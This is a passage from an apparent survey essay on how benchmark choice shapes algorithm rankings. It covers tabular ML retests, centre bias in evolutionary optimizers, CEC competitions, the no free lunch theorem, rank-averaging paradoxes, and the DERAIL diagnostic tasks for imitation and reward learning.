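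More recently, Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, audited research on SMOTE, a technique that balances a dataset by adding artificial examples of the rarer class, each placed between two real ones. In papers proposing new methods, those methods beat SMOTE in 79.0% of the comparisons that weren't ties. Independent studies found that the gains from such oversampling shrank when researchers used a strong classifier and tuned its decision threshold. Both of Salzberg's mechanisms would produce this pattern. The 79% alone is weak evidence, though, because researchers propose new methods that they expect to be better.

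### How concentrated the use of datasets is

These mechanisms need many researchers to share a few datasets. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured this in 26,691 papers on 133 machine learning tasks, using records from the website Papers With Code. For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that economists use for incomes. If papers use dataset $i$ of $n$ a total of $x_i$ times, and the average is $\bar{x}$, then

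$$G = \frac{n}{n-1} \cdot \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}.$$

Koch and colleagues measured how concentrated dataset use was within each task with a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if papers use all the datasets equally and 1 if they use only one. By 2020, the median for a task was 0.60. A task with ten datasets would have that value if researchers used one of them 16 times and the other nine once each. After allowing for the size and age of each task, they estimated that concentration had risen by 0.113 since 2015, though the rise was weaker in language processing. Across all tasks, datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all use.

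Newer counts look similar. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) found 270 datasets in 517 papers, a few of which dominated. In robotics, *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) calls one suite, LIBERO, the most widely used test of vision-language-action models, which are policies that follow written instructions using camera images.

When a field concentrates on a few datasets, its methods may adapt to them, but concentration alone doesn't show that they have. Sharing too few tests also makes methods hard to compare. In *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models*, Corley, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) audited 152 papers on models trained on satellite images and found 401 benchmarks. The three most popular made up 10.6% of evaluations, and 35% of the papers with usable data used none of the top ten. Even when papers reported the same model on the same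 benchmark with nominally the same procedure, 47 of 252 sets of results differed by at least five points. Nobody could rank these models from the literature. Yet the Gini coefficient, which measures concentration, was 0.51, not far below Koch's median, so it is a poor guide to whether papers share enough tests to compare methods.

### Old rankings on larger collections

Researchers on tabular data have recently retested some well-known rankings, especially those of neural networks against boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. In *Towards Quantifying the Effect of Datasets for Benchmarking*, Kohli, Feurer and colleagues (2024) gathered 187 datasets from recent papers on this question. Half were more than 20 years old, and the two most popular dated from 1996 and 1998. The team ran 11 algorithms on all of them and found that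 rankings from small subsets could contradict one another. When they sorted the datasets by age and ranked the algorithms on ten at a time, the leader changed repeatedly, though with so few datasets chance could explain much of this.

Better tuning produced the clearest reversal. In *Unreflected Use of Tabular Data Repositories Can Undermine Research Quality*, Tschalzev, Purucker and colleagues (2025) returned to 36 datasets from TabZilla, a widely used benchmark whose creators had tried at most 30 settings per model. Tschalzev's team tried 100 and chose between them by five-fold cross-validation, which trains on four fifths of the data, checks on the remaining fifth and repeats until every fifth has been used for checking. They then averaged the predictions of the five resulting models. This improved the average rank of a multilayer perceptron, the plainest kind of neural network, from 10.8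 to 2.1, ahead of all 18 original models. The same treatment improved the average rank of XGBoost, a boosted-tree program, from 5.6 to 1.8, which kept it ahead of the perceptron.

So the order of these two models held when both got the extra effort, but either could overtake every model in the original comparison when it alone got it. The mistake also affected later work, as Tschalzev and colleagues list five studies that compared their own methods only with TabZilla's published scores, which they could have beaten without any new idea. The original study's explanations of when neural networks win did not hold up either. The correlation between one dataset property and the gap between neural networks and trees was −0.90 under the old procedure and −0.16 under the new one.

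For *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) inspected 1,053 datasets from 13 earlier benchmarks and kept 51. Those they rejected included duplicates, images in table form and data with leaked answers. They also found that benchmarks often used the same name for different versions of a dataset, sometimes with a different quantity to predict. On the 51 datasets, boosted trees remained strong, but neural networks caught up when the researchers combined several tuned versions of each model, and pretrained models did best on small datasets. The models, tuning and data all differed from those in older studies, so these results don't show how much the old datasets had skewed the rankings.

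*TabReD* (2024) isolates one cause more cleanly, using eight industrial datasets in which conditions drift over time. Methods ranked differently when they were trained on earlier cases and tested on later ones than when the cases were split at random, as in most academic benchmarks. Simple neural networks and boosted trees did best on these datasets. Researchers who test only on random splits would not notice the other methods' weakness. But drift is a real difference between tasks, and it would matter even if nobody had ever reused a dataset.

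Even collections that sample the same kinds of task will rank methods somewhat differently, because each holds a limited number of datasets. According to *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark of tables that contain text, if two collections are independent samples from the same population of datasets, each one's ranking should be closer to the ranking over the whole population than to the other's. The disagreement between them therefore overstates how wrong either one is. But tabular benchmarks often aren't independent. Tschalzev and colleagues point out that TabZilla reuses tasks from an older benchmark, and collections that share datasets will tend to agree more than independent ones would.

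## What optimization research learned from its own test problems

Optimization research offers cleaner experiments than the retests on tabular data, which usually changed several things at once. Optimization algorithms search for the input that minimizes some quantity, such as the length of a delivery route. Researchers often test them on problems defined by formulas, so they can change one property of a problem, like where its solution lies, and keep the rest the same.

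### The bin-packing dispute

Bin packing is the task of fitting items of various sizes into as few bins of equal capacity as possible. No known algorithm solves every case quickly, so researchers rely on heuristics, which usually find good packings but don't guarantee the best one. In 1996 Falkenauer published test problems for bin packing along with a genetic algorithm, which builds new packings from the best ones found so far. For five of these problems, researchers still had only a conjecture that the best reported packing was optimal.

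Gent (1997), in *Heuristic Solution of Open Bin Packing Problems*, solved all five, either by hand or with very simple heuristics. Gent disproved four of the conjectures by finding better packings and proved the fifth. Some of the resulting heuristics beat Falkenauer's published solutions and ran up to 10,000 times faster. Gent concluded that benchmark problems should be hard and that these were not.

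Falkenauer (1998), in *On method overfitting*, agreed that benchmark problems should be hard, but thought it more important that methods be useful for more than beating a particular benchmark. Falkenauer argued that researchers who concentrate on one set of problems can easily end up publishing work of little general use. Gent (1999), in *A Response to "On method overfitting"*, replied that if special-purpose methods can overfit a benchmark, general methods can too. The reply cites Holte's one-attribute rules, which had similarly embarrassed the makers of decision trees.

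Gent's solutions showed that the five problems were easy and that a sophisticated algorithm had missed better answers to most of them, so its results there were poor evidence of its power. But solving five problems by hand doesn't produce a method that works on other problems, and to that extent Falkenauer's objection was fair. Gent's reply was fair too, since a designer can also adjust a genetic algorithm until it suits the test problems. None of this showed that either researcher's methods had overfitted. To show that, someone would have had to run both on new problems.

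Both complaints can also apply to the same work. *Solution of Bin Packing Instances in Falkenauer T Class* (2025) presents a simple algorithm for 80 other Falkenauer problems that were reputed to be difficult. The algorithm solves all 80 in 1.18 seconds in one mode and 2.39 seconds in another. Falkenauer had built these problems so that the best packing fills each bin completely with exactly three items.

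One of them has 60 items totaling 20,000 and bins that hold 1,000, so it needs at least 20 bins. The 18th and 19th largest items have sizes 382 and 376, and the smallest has size 251. Together they come to 1,009, too much for one bin, so the 19 largest items must all go in separate bins. The 26th, 27th and 28th largest items add up to only 986, so the largest item in the remaining bin must be one of the 20th to the 25th. That leaves six cases to try, and in each the algorithm only has to find two items to go with each large one. The problems were easier than they looked, as Gent had found with the other five. But the algorithm only works where one can list the acceptable groups of three in advance, the kind of narrowness Falkenauer complained about.

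### Winning by going to the middle

Many optimization algorithms minimise a function without access to its formula. They evaluate candidate solutions and use the resulting values to choose the next candidates. Researchers have long tested such algorithms on a small set of standard functions, most of which have their minimum at the origin, in the exact centre of the search space. An algorithm that drifts towards the centre will find that minimum even if it is bad at searching.

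The simplest of these functions, Sphere, adds up the squares of the variables:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{30} x_i^2, \qquad -100 \le x_i \le 100.$$

A procedure that ignores $f$ and halves every variable at each step can start in a corner, where every variable is 100 and $f$ is 300,000, and bring $f$ below $10^{-8}$ in 23 steps. If the minimum is moved to −20 for every variable, the procedure takes the same steps to the same place, where $f$ is now $30 \times 20^2 = 12{,}000$. The move would hardly affect an algorithm that used the values of $f$.

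Kůdela (2023), in *The Evolutionary Computation Methods No One Should Use*, turned this into a test and applied it to 90 methods published between 1987 and 2022. Each method ran 20 times on each of 13 functions of 30 variables, with at most 50,000 evaluations per run. Kůdela then shifted every function by a tenth of its range and ran everything again. For function $i$, let $r_i$ be the average error after the shift divided by the average error before it, with anything below $10^{-8}$ counted as $10^{-8}$. The score is the geometric mean

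$$G = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{13} r_i\right)^{1/13}.$$

A method without centre bias should have a $G$ of about 1, and Kůdela counted any method above 10 as biased. Because $G$ is a geometric mean, one extreme ratio does not determine whether a method counts as biased. One method did 49,500 times worse on one shifted function, but its $G$ was only 3.95 because its other ratios were small.

Of the 90 methods, 47 were biased. The threshold of 10 is arbitrary, but it hardly matters, since 37 of the 47 scored above 1,000. The effect on a comparison is easy to see in the average errors of two methods, L-SHADE (2014), which has served as the basis for many competition winners, and the Runge Kutta Optimizer, or RKO (2021):

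| Function | L-SHADE, original | RKO, original | L-SHADE, shifted | RKO, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rastrigin | 10.8 | 0.00000001 | 11.0 | 29.9 |
| Ackley | 0.0000002 | 0.00000001 | 0.0000003 | 2.86 |
| Schwefel 1.2 | 0.0004 | 0.00000001 | 0.0004 | 0.05 |
| Rosenbrock | 20.7 | 25.3 | 21.2 | 39.9 |
| Schwefel 2.26 | 164 | 4,190 | 180 | 4,900 |

RKO did better than L-SHADE on six of the 13 original functions, tied on four and did worse on three. It did worse on all 13 shifted functions. The original results included one warning sign, since RKO was already well behind on Schwefel 2.26, whose minimum is far from the centre.

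This is stronger evidence of adaptation to a benchmark than anything from tabular data. The shifted functions pose practically the same problem as the originals, so a different kind of task can't explain RKO's collapse. Harris hawks optimization, another popular method, scored 162,000 on Kůdela's test. In *Hybrid metaheuristics for architectural design optimization under small evaluation and wall-clock budgets*, Ambrosini (2026) ranked it first among the algorithms tested on standard functions of 30 variables, but last after shifting and rotating them. Ambrosini allowed only 1,200 evaluations per run, so the problem also occurs in short runs.

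The standard test functions are old, but the earliest biased method in Kůdela's sample dates from 2012. Most new methods from the last few years of the sample were biased. Three researchers who often work together account for 20 of the 47 biased methods, while most of the other designers had only one or two. Kůdela's test can't show whether any of them intended the bias. It could be accidental, because a method that happens to pull towards the centre gets excellent scores and is easier to publish. The 90 methods came from two public code collections, so the share of biased methods in the whole literature could be higher or lower than half.

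Researchers knew the remedy well before Kůdela's survey. *A Prescription of Methodological Guidelines for Comparing Bio-inspired Optimization Algorithms* (2020) describes shifting and rotation as standard precautions and criticizes many researchers for testing new methods only on benchmarks they put together themselves.

### How the CEC competitions changed their winners

Rotation takes away a different shortcut. Some functions are a sum of terms that each depend on a single variable, and an algorithm can minimise these by adjusting the variables one at a time. With $f = y_1^2 + 100y_2^2$, two adjustments are enough. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees, so that the algorithm controls $x_1$ and $x_2$, where

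$$y_1 = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad y_2 = \frac{x_1 - x_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

At $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ the value is 2. Changing $x_1$ alone can lower the value only to 1.98, at $x_1 = 0.98$. The way down now runs diagonally along a narrow valley, so an algorithm that moves along one axis at a time can take only small steps.

Differential evolution, the family that L-SHADE belongs to, does not have this problem. It keeps a population of candidates and combines three of them to make a new one, $v = a + F(b - c)$, where $F$ sets the size of the step. If the axes rotate, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $v$ all rotate together, so the step works equally well in any direction. The algorithm then swaps some variables between the new candidate and an old one. This swap depends on the axes, but L-SHADE adjusts how often it swaps based on what has worked, and it swaps very little on rotated functions.

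The IEEE Congress on Evolutionary Computation (CEC) runs regular competitions for such algorithms. Novák, Bezděk and colleagues (2026), in *A Longitudinal Analysis of the CEC Single-Objective Competitions (2010–2024)*, traced how the winners changed along with the test problems:

| Year | Test problems | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Functions of 1,000 variables | Genetic search with added local search |
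| 2011 | 22 real engineering problems | A genetic algorithm |
| 2013 | Synthetic functions | A hybrid built on CMA-ES |
| 2014 | Synthetic functions with rotation throughout | L-SHADE |
| 2022 | Shift and rotation on all 12 functions | An ensemble of four optimizers |

(CMA-ES learns which directions are promising from the candidates that succeed. It needs time for this, since with 30 variables it has 465 numbers to estimate.)

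Variants of L-SHADE won again in 2015 and 2016. Novák and colleagues suggest that differential evolution may have done so well since 2014 because it suits rotated valleys, and that it may not be a better optimizer in general. That is plausible, but the list of winners can't establish it, because the entrants also changed every year. SHADE, the direct predecessor of L-SHADE, had already come fourth in 2013, behind three hybrids of CMA-ES, and L-SHADE improved on it.

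The 2021 competition was closer to an experiment, since the organisers could switch shift and rotation on and off for the same entrants. These are the ranks that Novák and colleagues report for seven of them:

| Algorithm | Rank with the minimum at the centre | Rank with shift and rotation |
|---|---|---|
| APGSK-IMODE | 1 | 4 |
| MadDE | 2 | 6 |
| L-SHADE | 3 | 8 |
| NL-SHADE-RSP | 5 | 1 |
| DEDMNA | 6 | 3 |
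| jDE21 | 7 | 2 |
| RB-IPOP-CMA-ES | 9 | 9 |

Of the 21 pairs of entrants, 11 kept their order and 10 changed it, so Kendall's tau is 0.05, close to the 0 expected if the two rankings were unrelated. The three leaders fell behind the next three but kept their order among themselves, and the last entrant stayed last. Novák and colleagues therefore overstate the change when they write that the order inverted entirely.

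Centre bias, which they blame for the change, can't be the whole explanation. L-SHADE fell from third to eighth even though Kůdela gave it a $G$ of 1.03, which means no centre bias. The second ranking uses functions that are rotated as well as shifted, so some of the newer entrants may cope better with rotation, which would be a real difference in what the algorithms are good at.

Novák and colleagues also describe a study by Biedrzycki in which switching off two of the 2022 winner's four optimizers made it rank higher than the version that had won. Biedrzycki also found that the code of many winning algorithms contained fixed constants that the accompanying papers didn't mention, and that these constants often affected performance more than the papers' new ideas. Anyone who rebuilt such a winner from its paper would get a different algorithm, possibly with a different rank.

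### The 2020 winners on older problems

If designers fit their algorithms to the latest competition, that competition's winners should do less well on earlier problems. Piotrowski, Napiorkowski and Piotrowska (2023), in *Choice of benchmark optimization problems does matter*, ran 73 algorithms, the oldest from the 1960s, on the CEC problem sets from 2011, 2014, 2017 and 2020. They varied the number of variables to make nine competitions from the four sets. Almost all the algorithms that did best on the 2020 set performed moderately or poorly on the older sets, including the real engineering problems of 2011. The algorithms that did best on the older sets were more flexible.

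This looks like what Falkenauer feared, but Piotrowski and colleagues urge caution because the 2020 competition had fewer problems and allowed many more function calls than the earlier ones, and because they ran every algorithm with its designers' settings. They recommend repeating the comparison with each algorithm tuned separately for each problem set.

Both reasons matter, because the right settings depend on the length of the run. An algorithm set up for a long run explores widely at first and narrows its search late, so it can look poor if the run is cut short. L-SHADE, for example, shrinks its population over the run, on a schedule meant for budgets of at least 10,000 evaluations. With a budget of 1,200, Ambrosini delayed the shrinking so that the population stayed at full size for three quarters of the run. That change alone improved three variants of L-SHADE in 40 of 51 comparisons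 and made none of them significantly worse. Ambrosini also cites earlier studies in which rankings changed substantially when the budget fell by a factor of ten or a hundred.

The 2020 winners may therefore have suited long runs rather than the 2020 functions in particular. Running all 73 algorithms on the 2020 functions with the older budget, and on the older functions with the 2020 budget, would test this. Novák and colleagues treat the conflict between the 2020 and 2011 results as a sign that recent winners are "hyper-tuned" to synthetic functions with generous budgets. The claim about budgets is well supported, but the comparison changed the conditions along with the problems, so it can't show how much the choice of functions contributed.

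Designers of synthetic suites also often choose functions for a purpose other than ranking. *Benchmarking that Matters* (Kononova, van Stein and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of BBOB, a suite about as popular as CEC's. BBOB includes both a sphere and a very elongated ellipsoid because comparing an algorithm's results on the two shows how it copes with functions that are much steeper in some directions than in others. The elongation is deliberately extreme, whether or not real problems look like that. Averaging results over such functions to find a winner therefore favors algorithms that handle the properties the designers chose to include.

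### What carries over to learning from human data

Robot tasks also have known structure that an algorithm can exploit. In the standard Hopper task, for example, the episode ends when the robot falls. If an imitation algorithm learns a reward that is always positive, the policy gets more reward by staying upright longer, whatever the demonstrations show. The robot can therefore do well even if the algorithm has learned little from the expert, just as an optimizer can do well on some test functions by halving every variable. The *seals* library removes such hints from its altered tasks, as Kůdela's shift does for test functions.

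The parallel isn't exact, because shifting a function leaves its difficulty almost unchanged, while a new rule for ending episodes may make a robot task harder for every method. A drop in one method's score would therefore be only weak evidence that it had used the hint. Experimenters would have to check whether the suspected methods lose more than the others.

Optimization research also suggests that altered copies of a familiar problem are a limited test. Kononova and colleagues discuss programs that use the features of a new problem to choose an algorithm for it. Researchers usually train these programs on some shifted and rotated copies of the BBOB functions and test them on others, where a couple of features can be enough for nearly perfect choices. The test is much harder when whole functions are left out of training. *Evaluating Real-World Generalizability of Algorithm Selection Models*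 (2026) tested such programs on planning problems for robots and drones. Those trained only on BBOB and CEC functions often performed poorly, and the real problems had little in common with the synthetic ones. New starting positions for Hopper are a limited test for the same reason, because they are like new copies of a known function.

Kůdela's experiment took 46,800 runs, though, which was feasible because evaluating a formula takes almost no computation. Training a policy takes far more, so researchers can do only a few runs per task. Centre bias was also easy to spot because it changed errors by factors of thousands or millions. On robot tasks, a method that exploited a feature of one suite might gain only 0.05 in normalised score, which would be easy to miss with so few runs.

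The sources of noise also differ. On all but one of Kůdela's functions, the value at a given point is exact, so any variation between runs comes from the algorithm's random choices. In imitation learning, results also depend on who gave the demonstrations and which ones ended up in the dataset, and rerunning the algorithm with new seeds doesn't vary either of these. An optimizer can choose which points to evaluate within its budget, whereas an offline imitation algorithm can only use the demonstrations it is given. If two suites differ in both their tasks and the number of demonstrations they supply, a change in ranking between them is as hard to interpret as the results of Piotrowski and colleagues.

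Finally, the designer of a synthetic function knows where its minimum is and can move it. Even in optimization, practitioners often lack such knowledge about real problems. In a poll of practitioners that Kononova and colleagues cite, covering 45 real problems, the range of possible values was unknown for about 40% of them. Reward learning with a synthetic teacher offers nearly the same control as a synthetic function, because the experimenter wrote the true reward and can change it. When real people do the judging, the experimenter has no such formula to change.

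## The view that there is no single ranking to preserve

Kůdela's experiment showed why certain optimizers had scored well, which the scores alone could not do. Hooker (1995), in *Testing Heuristics*, had already argued that researchers should spend most of their effort on such explanations and much less on finding winners. If different tasks favour different algorithms, there is no true order for a benchmark suite to preserve or distort. Hooker's argument then implies that when two suites rank algorithms differently, researchers should find out which conditions caused the difference.

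### Races and controlled experiments

Hooker compared the usual study of an algorithm to a track meet. A researcher has an idea, writes the fastest program possible, runs it against its rivals on standard problems and publishes if it wins. But the programs differ in many ways at once, so nobody learns which difference made the winner faster.

The races also affect which problems and methods stay in use. A test problem usually enters the literature in a paper about an algorithm that solves it well. Once a set of such problems becomes standard, a new method with different strengths scores badly on them, and its inventor may never publish it. A field's published methods can therefore come to fit its benchmarks even if nobody tunes anything, because methods that might have changed the ranking go unpublished.

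Hooker's alternative was the controlled experiment, and his main example came from satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes every formula in a set true. Many programs pick a variable, try it as true and then as false, simplify the formulas and repeat. Their performance depends heavily on the branching rule, which picks the variable. Hooker and V. Vinay considered two explanations of why some rules work better. Good rules might lead to subproblems that are likely to have a solution, or they might simplify the remaining formulas the most. They built mathematical models of both explanations, derived predictions and tested them on plain programs. The predictions from the first explanation failed, while those from the second fitted the results. The programs were deliberately slower than the best published ones, because the extra devices in fast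 programs would have hidden the effect of the rule.

To learn which kinds of problem suit an algorithm, Hooker suggested listing the factors that might matter, such as size and density, and generating a batch of problems for every combination. This only works if the experimenter thinks of the right factors, and Hooker admitted that there is no easy way to find them. For example, random satisfiability problems tend to be hard when the ratio of formulas to variables is near a critical value, but practical problems with the same ratio vary widely in difficulty.

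### The no free lunch theorem

People often support the view that no ranking is universal with a theorem from Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. Let $f$ be a problem that assigns a value to each of a finite number of candidate solutions, and let $y$ be the sequence of values that algorithm $a$ finds in $m$ tries without repeating a candidate. For any two algorithms,

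$$\sum_f P(y \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(y \mid f, m, a_2),$$

where the sums run over all possible problems. Any measure of performance based on $y$ therefore has the same average for both.

Suppose an algorithm has to find a 1 among four candidates, each worth 0 or 1. There are 16 ways to assign the values. Whatever order it tries the candidates in, it finds a 1 on the first try in 8 cases, on the second in 4, on the third in 2 and on the fourth in 1. In the remaining case there is no 1.

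Wolpert and Macready concluded that researchers should be very wary of generalising from a few sample problems. But the theorem gives equal weight to every problem, including the vast majority that have no pattern. Igel and Toussaint (2004), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*, show that this is a special case. For a set of equally likely problems, all algorithms tie only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling any problem's values among the candidates always gives a problem in the set. With four candidates and two values, 31 of the 65,535 possible sets meet this condition, and the share shrinks extremely fast as the problems get larger.

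Realistic tasks almost never meet this condition. If two nearly identical robot movements usually have similar results, shuffling the results among the movements destroys that pattern and produces a task no real robot would face. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) makes the same point about machine learning, where the problems people care about share a lot of structure.

So the theorem is poor support for the claim that rankings don't carry over between realistic suites. It doesn't follow that they do, since an algorithm can exploit one kind of structure and fail on another. Wolpert and Macready's framework is more helpful here than the theorem itself. If $P(f)$ is the probability of meeting problem $f$, then

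$$P(y \mid m, a) = \sum_f P(f)\,P(y \mid f, m, a).$$

$P(f)$ corresponds to the target distribution. Together with a measure of performance, it determines a ranking of the algorithms, apart from ties. The view that there is no single ranking then amounts to the claim that reasonable target distributions produce different rankings, which needs evidence from actual tasks.

### How a third algorithm can reverse the order of two others

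Some disagreement comes from the arithmetic. Averaging ranks across tasks, as Chan and colleagues did, makes the order of two algorithms depend on what else is in the table. In the 2022 results from the *imitation* library, DAgger beats GAIL on three robots and loses on two. Now add an imaginary copy of GAIL that does very slightly worse than GAIL on every robot:

| | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Swimmer | Walker | Average rank |
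|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Two algorithms* | | | | | | |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.4 |
| GAIL | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.6 |
| *Three algorithms* | | | | | | |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1.8 |
| GAIL | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Weaker GAIL | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.6 |

GAIL now leads, although neither its scores nor DAgger's have changed. The copy pushes DAgger down a place wherever DAgger loses, but it never pushes GAIL down. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, warn that this can easily happen when a paper includes several weaker variants of its own method. They also compared two versions of a classifier called naive Bayes on 54 datasets, each time including a different pair of classifiers from a pool of five others. The usual test on average ranks found a significant difference between the two versions with only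 seven of the ten possible pairs.

In *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations*, Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues (2023) found that replacing another algorithm in the comparison reversed the ranking of InceptionTime and DrCIF in published results on 108 time series datasets. InceptionTime ranked higher when the comparison included ResNet, a weaker relative of InceptionTime. When they replaced ResNet with STSF, a weaker relative of DrCIF, DrCIF ranked higher, and its lead was statistically significant.

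Both teams recommend comparing algorithms in pairs instead. That removes the influence of other algorithms on each comparison, but the results may not produce a consistent ranking. In *Paradoxes in Numerical Comparison of Optimization Algorithms*, Liu, Gehrlein and colleagues (2019) ran three standard optimizers and found a set of five problems on which a genetic algorithm beat particle swarm, particle swarm beat simulated annealing, and simulated annealing beat the genetic algorithm, each by three problems to two. They selected the problems to show that such cycles exist, so the example isn't evidence that cycles are common. If every order of three algorithms were equally likely on each of three tasks, a cycle would appear in 12 of 216 cases, or 5.6%. The 2022 robot results contain no cycles, since DAgger beats GAIL, BC and AIRL on most robots, GAIL beats BC and AIRL, and BC beats AIRL.

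These paradoxes are a good reason not to average ranks, but they support the wider view only weakly. An average of normalised scores avoids the problem, because each algorithm's average depends only on its own results. Even with average ranks, adding a third algorithm can reverse the order of two others only if each of them beats the other on at least one task.

### Diagnostic tasks for learning from people

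*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) tests imitation and reward learning algorithms using something close to Hooker's approach. Its nine kinds of small task follow three design rules. Each task should test one strength or weakness, so that a failure points to its cause (isolation). Each should also be as simple as possible, so that it runs quickly and works with many algorithms (parsimony). The suite as a whole should test a broad range of abilities (coverage).

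They tested BC, GAIL, AIRL, two older reward learning methods and the preference method of Christiano and colleagues, several of them in more than one implementation. Each ran with 15 seeds for 500,000 steps. Nobody tuned the hyperparameters, which mostly stayed at their default values. The preference method learned from a synthetic teacher, and the others received 500,000 steps of demonstrations by an optimal expert. Six of the tasks gave these results:

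| Task | What the policy has to do | Results |
|---|---|---|
| RiskyPath | Take a safe route instead of a gamble | One older method did poorly, and its corrected version did well |
| NoisyObs | Reach the centre of a grid, ignoring 20 random inputs | BC was near-optimal |
| Parabola | Follow a curve with continuous movements | Most did well, but BC, one GAIL and one AIRL failed |
| LargestSum | Say which half of 50 numbers has the larger sum | BC matched the expert, and most others fell short |
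| ProcGoal | Walk to a nearby goal in a large grid | BC matched the expert, and most others scored lower |
| Sort | Put four numbers in order by swapping them | BC earned nothing, and a preference learner did best |

Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the older method that failed on RiskyPath, models the expert as if it could choose how chance events turn out. It therefore overvalues a gamble that sometimes reaches the goal sooner but has an even chance of losing 100 points. The designers expected this failure. BC was among the best on three of the six tasks and among the worst on two, which a single average would hide.

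### Termination bias

EarlyTerm gives the clearest reversal. The policy moves back and forth between two states for up to ten steps, and it can end the episode from the second state. In EarlyTerm+, every step earns a reward of 1, so the best policy keeps going. In EarlyTerm−, every step earns a reward of −1, so the best policy ends the episode after two steps.

GAIL doesn't see these rewards. It makes its own from the discriminator's output $D$, the estimated probability that a state-action pair came from the expert, and programmers have used two formulas:

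$$r = -\log(1-D) \qquad \text{or} \qquad r = \log D.$$

The first can never be negative and the second can never be positive. An episode that has ended earns nothing more. If the discriminator is completely unsure, with $D = 0.5$ everywhere, the first formula pays 0.69 per step and the second charges 0.69. Ten steps then earn 6.9 against 1.4 for two steps under the first formula, and lose 6.9 against 1.4 under the second. The first policy below is what the positive formula encourages, and the last is what the negative one encourages:

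| Policy | Average steps | Return on EarlyTerm+ | Normalised | Return on EarlyTerm− | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always continue | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | −10 | −3.27 |
| Act at random | 3.9 | 3.9 | 0 | −3.9 | 0 |
| Leave at once | 2 | 2 | −0.31 | −2 | 1.00 |

Freire and colleagues found this pattern in existing code. Two implementations of GAIL matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−, while Justin Fu's implementation did the opposite. They inferred that the first two learn positively biased rewards and Fu's learns negatively biased ones.

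Averaging normalised scores over the two tasks would still produce a winner. With negative scores cut off at −1, as in DERAIL, leaving at once scores 0.35 on average and always continuing scores 0. That lead comes entirely from the scaling, since both policies have an average raw return of 0. Which policy is better for a user depends on their mix of tasks. If a share $p$ of the tasks reward each step and the rest penalise it, always continuing has an average return of $10(2p-1)$ and leaving at once has $2(2p-1)$, so continuing is better exactly when $p$ is above one half.

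Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) had identified the bias two years earlier in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, and their example shows why training the discriminator better doesn't remove it. An expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal. Another policy goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again, and then to the goal. With the positive formula and an ideal discriminator, the reward is 0.69 for each step from 1 to 2, zero for the step back and 1.10 for the last step. At a discount of 0.99 per step, the total reward is 2.44 for the detour and 1.78 for the expert's route.

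The bias also affects larger tasks. On the standard Hopper, where falling ends the episode, Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the discriminator with a constant 0.5. The robot then learned nothing from the expert but still earned about 1,000, which is a third of the expert's return and more than BC earned. Like Ho and Ermon, they kept only every 20th step of the demonstrations in these experiments, and they note that BC is competitive with GAIL when it gets every step. GAIL with the positive formula failed completely on tasks where a robot arm had to reach or push a block as quickly as possible, even with 600 human demonstrations.

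Several standard robot tasks in OpenAI's Gym end early, so a method can benefit from this bias there. It cannot do so in DeepMind's Control Suite because, as *Imitation by Predicting Observations* (2021) points out, every episode lasts 1,000 steps.

Kostrikov and colleagues' remedy was to also learn a reward for the time after an episode ends. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, found that their version of this method did badly when an episode could end in several ways, as when opening any of four doors ended it but only the red one counted. They recommended $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which can be positive or negative, and showed that with a perfect discriminator the expert's behaviour earns the most reward. But AIRL already used that formula, and Kostrikov and colleagues had seen it fail early in training,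 a failure the proof doesn't rule out. An untrained policy is easy to tell from the expert, so most of its rewards are negative and it learns to end the episode.

Even EarlyTerm doesn't isolate the bias completely. The preference learner's results on it ranged from random to expert level, for a different reason. The program compared clips of equal length, which are all worth the same when every step has the same reward. The comparisons therefore contained no information, and the reward network kept its random starting values.

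### Branching and InitShift

Two other tasks reverse the order of demonstration learners and preference learners. In Branching, the policy makes ten choices between two options and earns a reward only if all ten are correct. The demonstrations contain the correct sequence, so algorithms that learn from them tend to do well. A preference learner has to find it first. Random choices succeed in one of every 1,024 episodes. Comparing two random episodes teaches the learner something only if exactly one of them succeeded, which happens in about 1 of every 500 comparisons. As expected, the preference method scored lower.

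InitShift is a small tree with two choices, left or right, and four possible endings:

| Path | Reward | Who can take it |
|---|---|---|
| Left, then left | 1 | Expert and learner |
| Left, then right | −1 | Expert and learner |
| Right, then left | −1 | Expert only |
| Right, then right | 2 | Expert only |

The expert starts at the top and always goes right twice. The learner starts after the left turn, in a state that no demonstration includes, and has one choice to make. Methods that learn rewards for state-action pairs mostly learn to favor going right and lose a point, which is worse than choosing at random. Methods that learn rewards for states alone have no information about either ending and do about as well as chance. The preference learner, the only algorithm that succeeded, compares episodes from the learner's own starting point, which can show directly that left is better.

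Which kind of feedback works better depends on the task, so neither result shows that one is better in general. Demonstrations help when success is hard to find by chance and the learner starts where the expert did. Preference comparisons help when the learner can reach the relevant outcomes itself but the expert never visited them. A suite with many tasks like Branching would favour demonstrations, and one with many like InitShift would favour preference comparisons.

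### From small tasks to choosing a method

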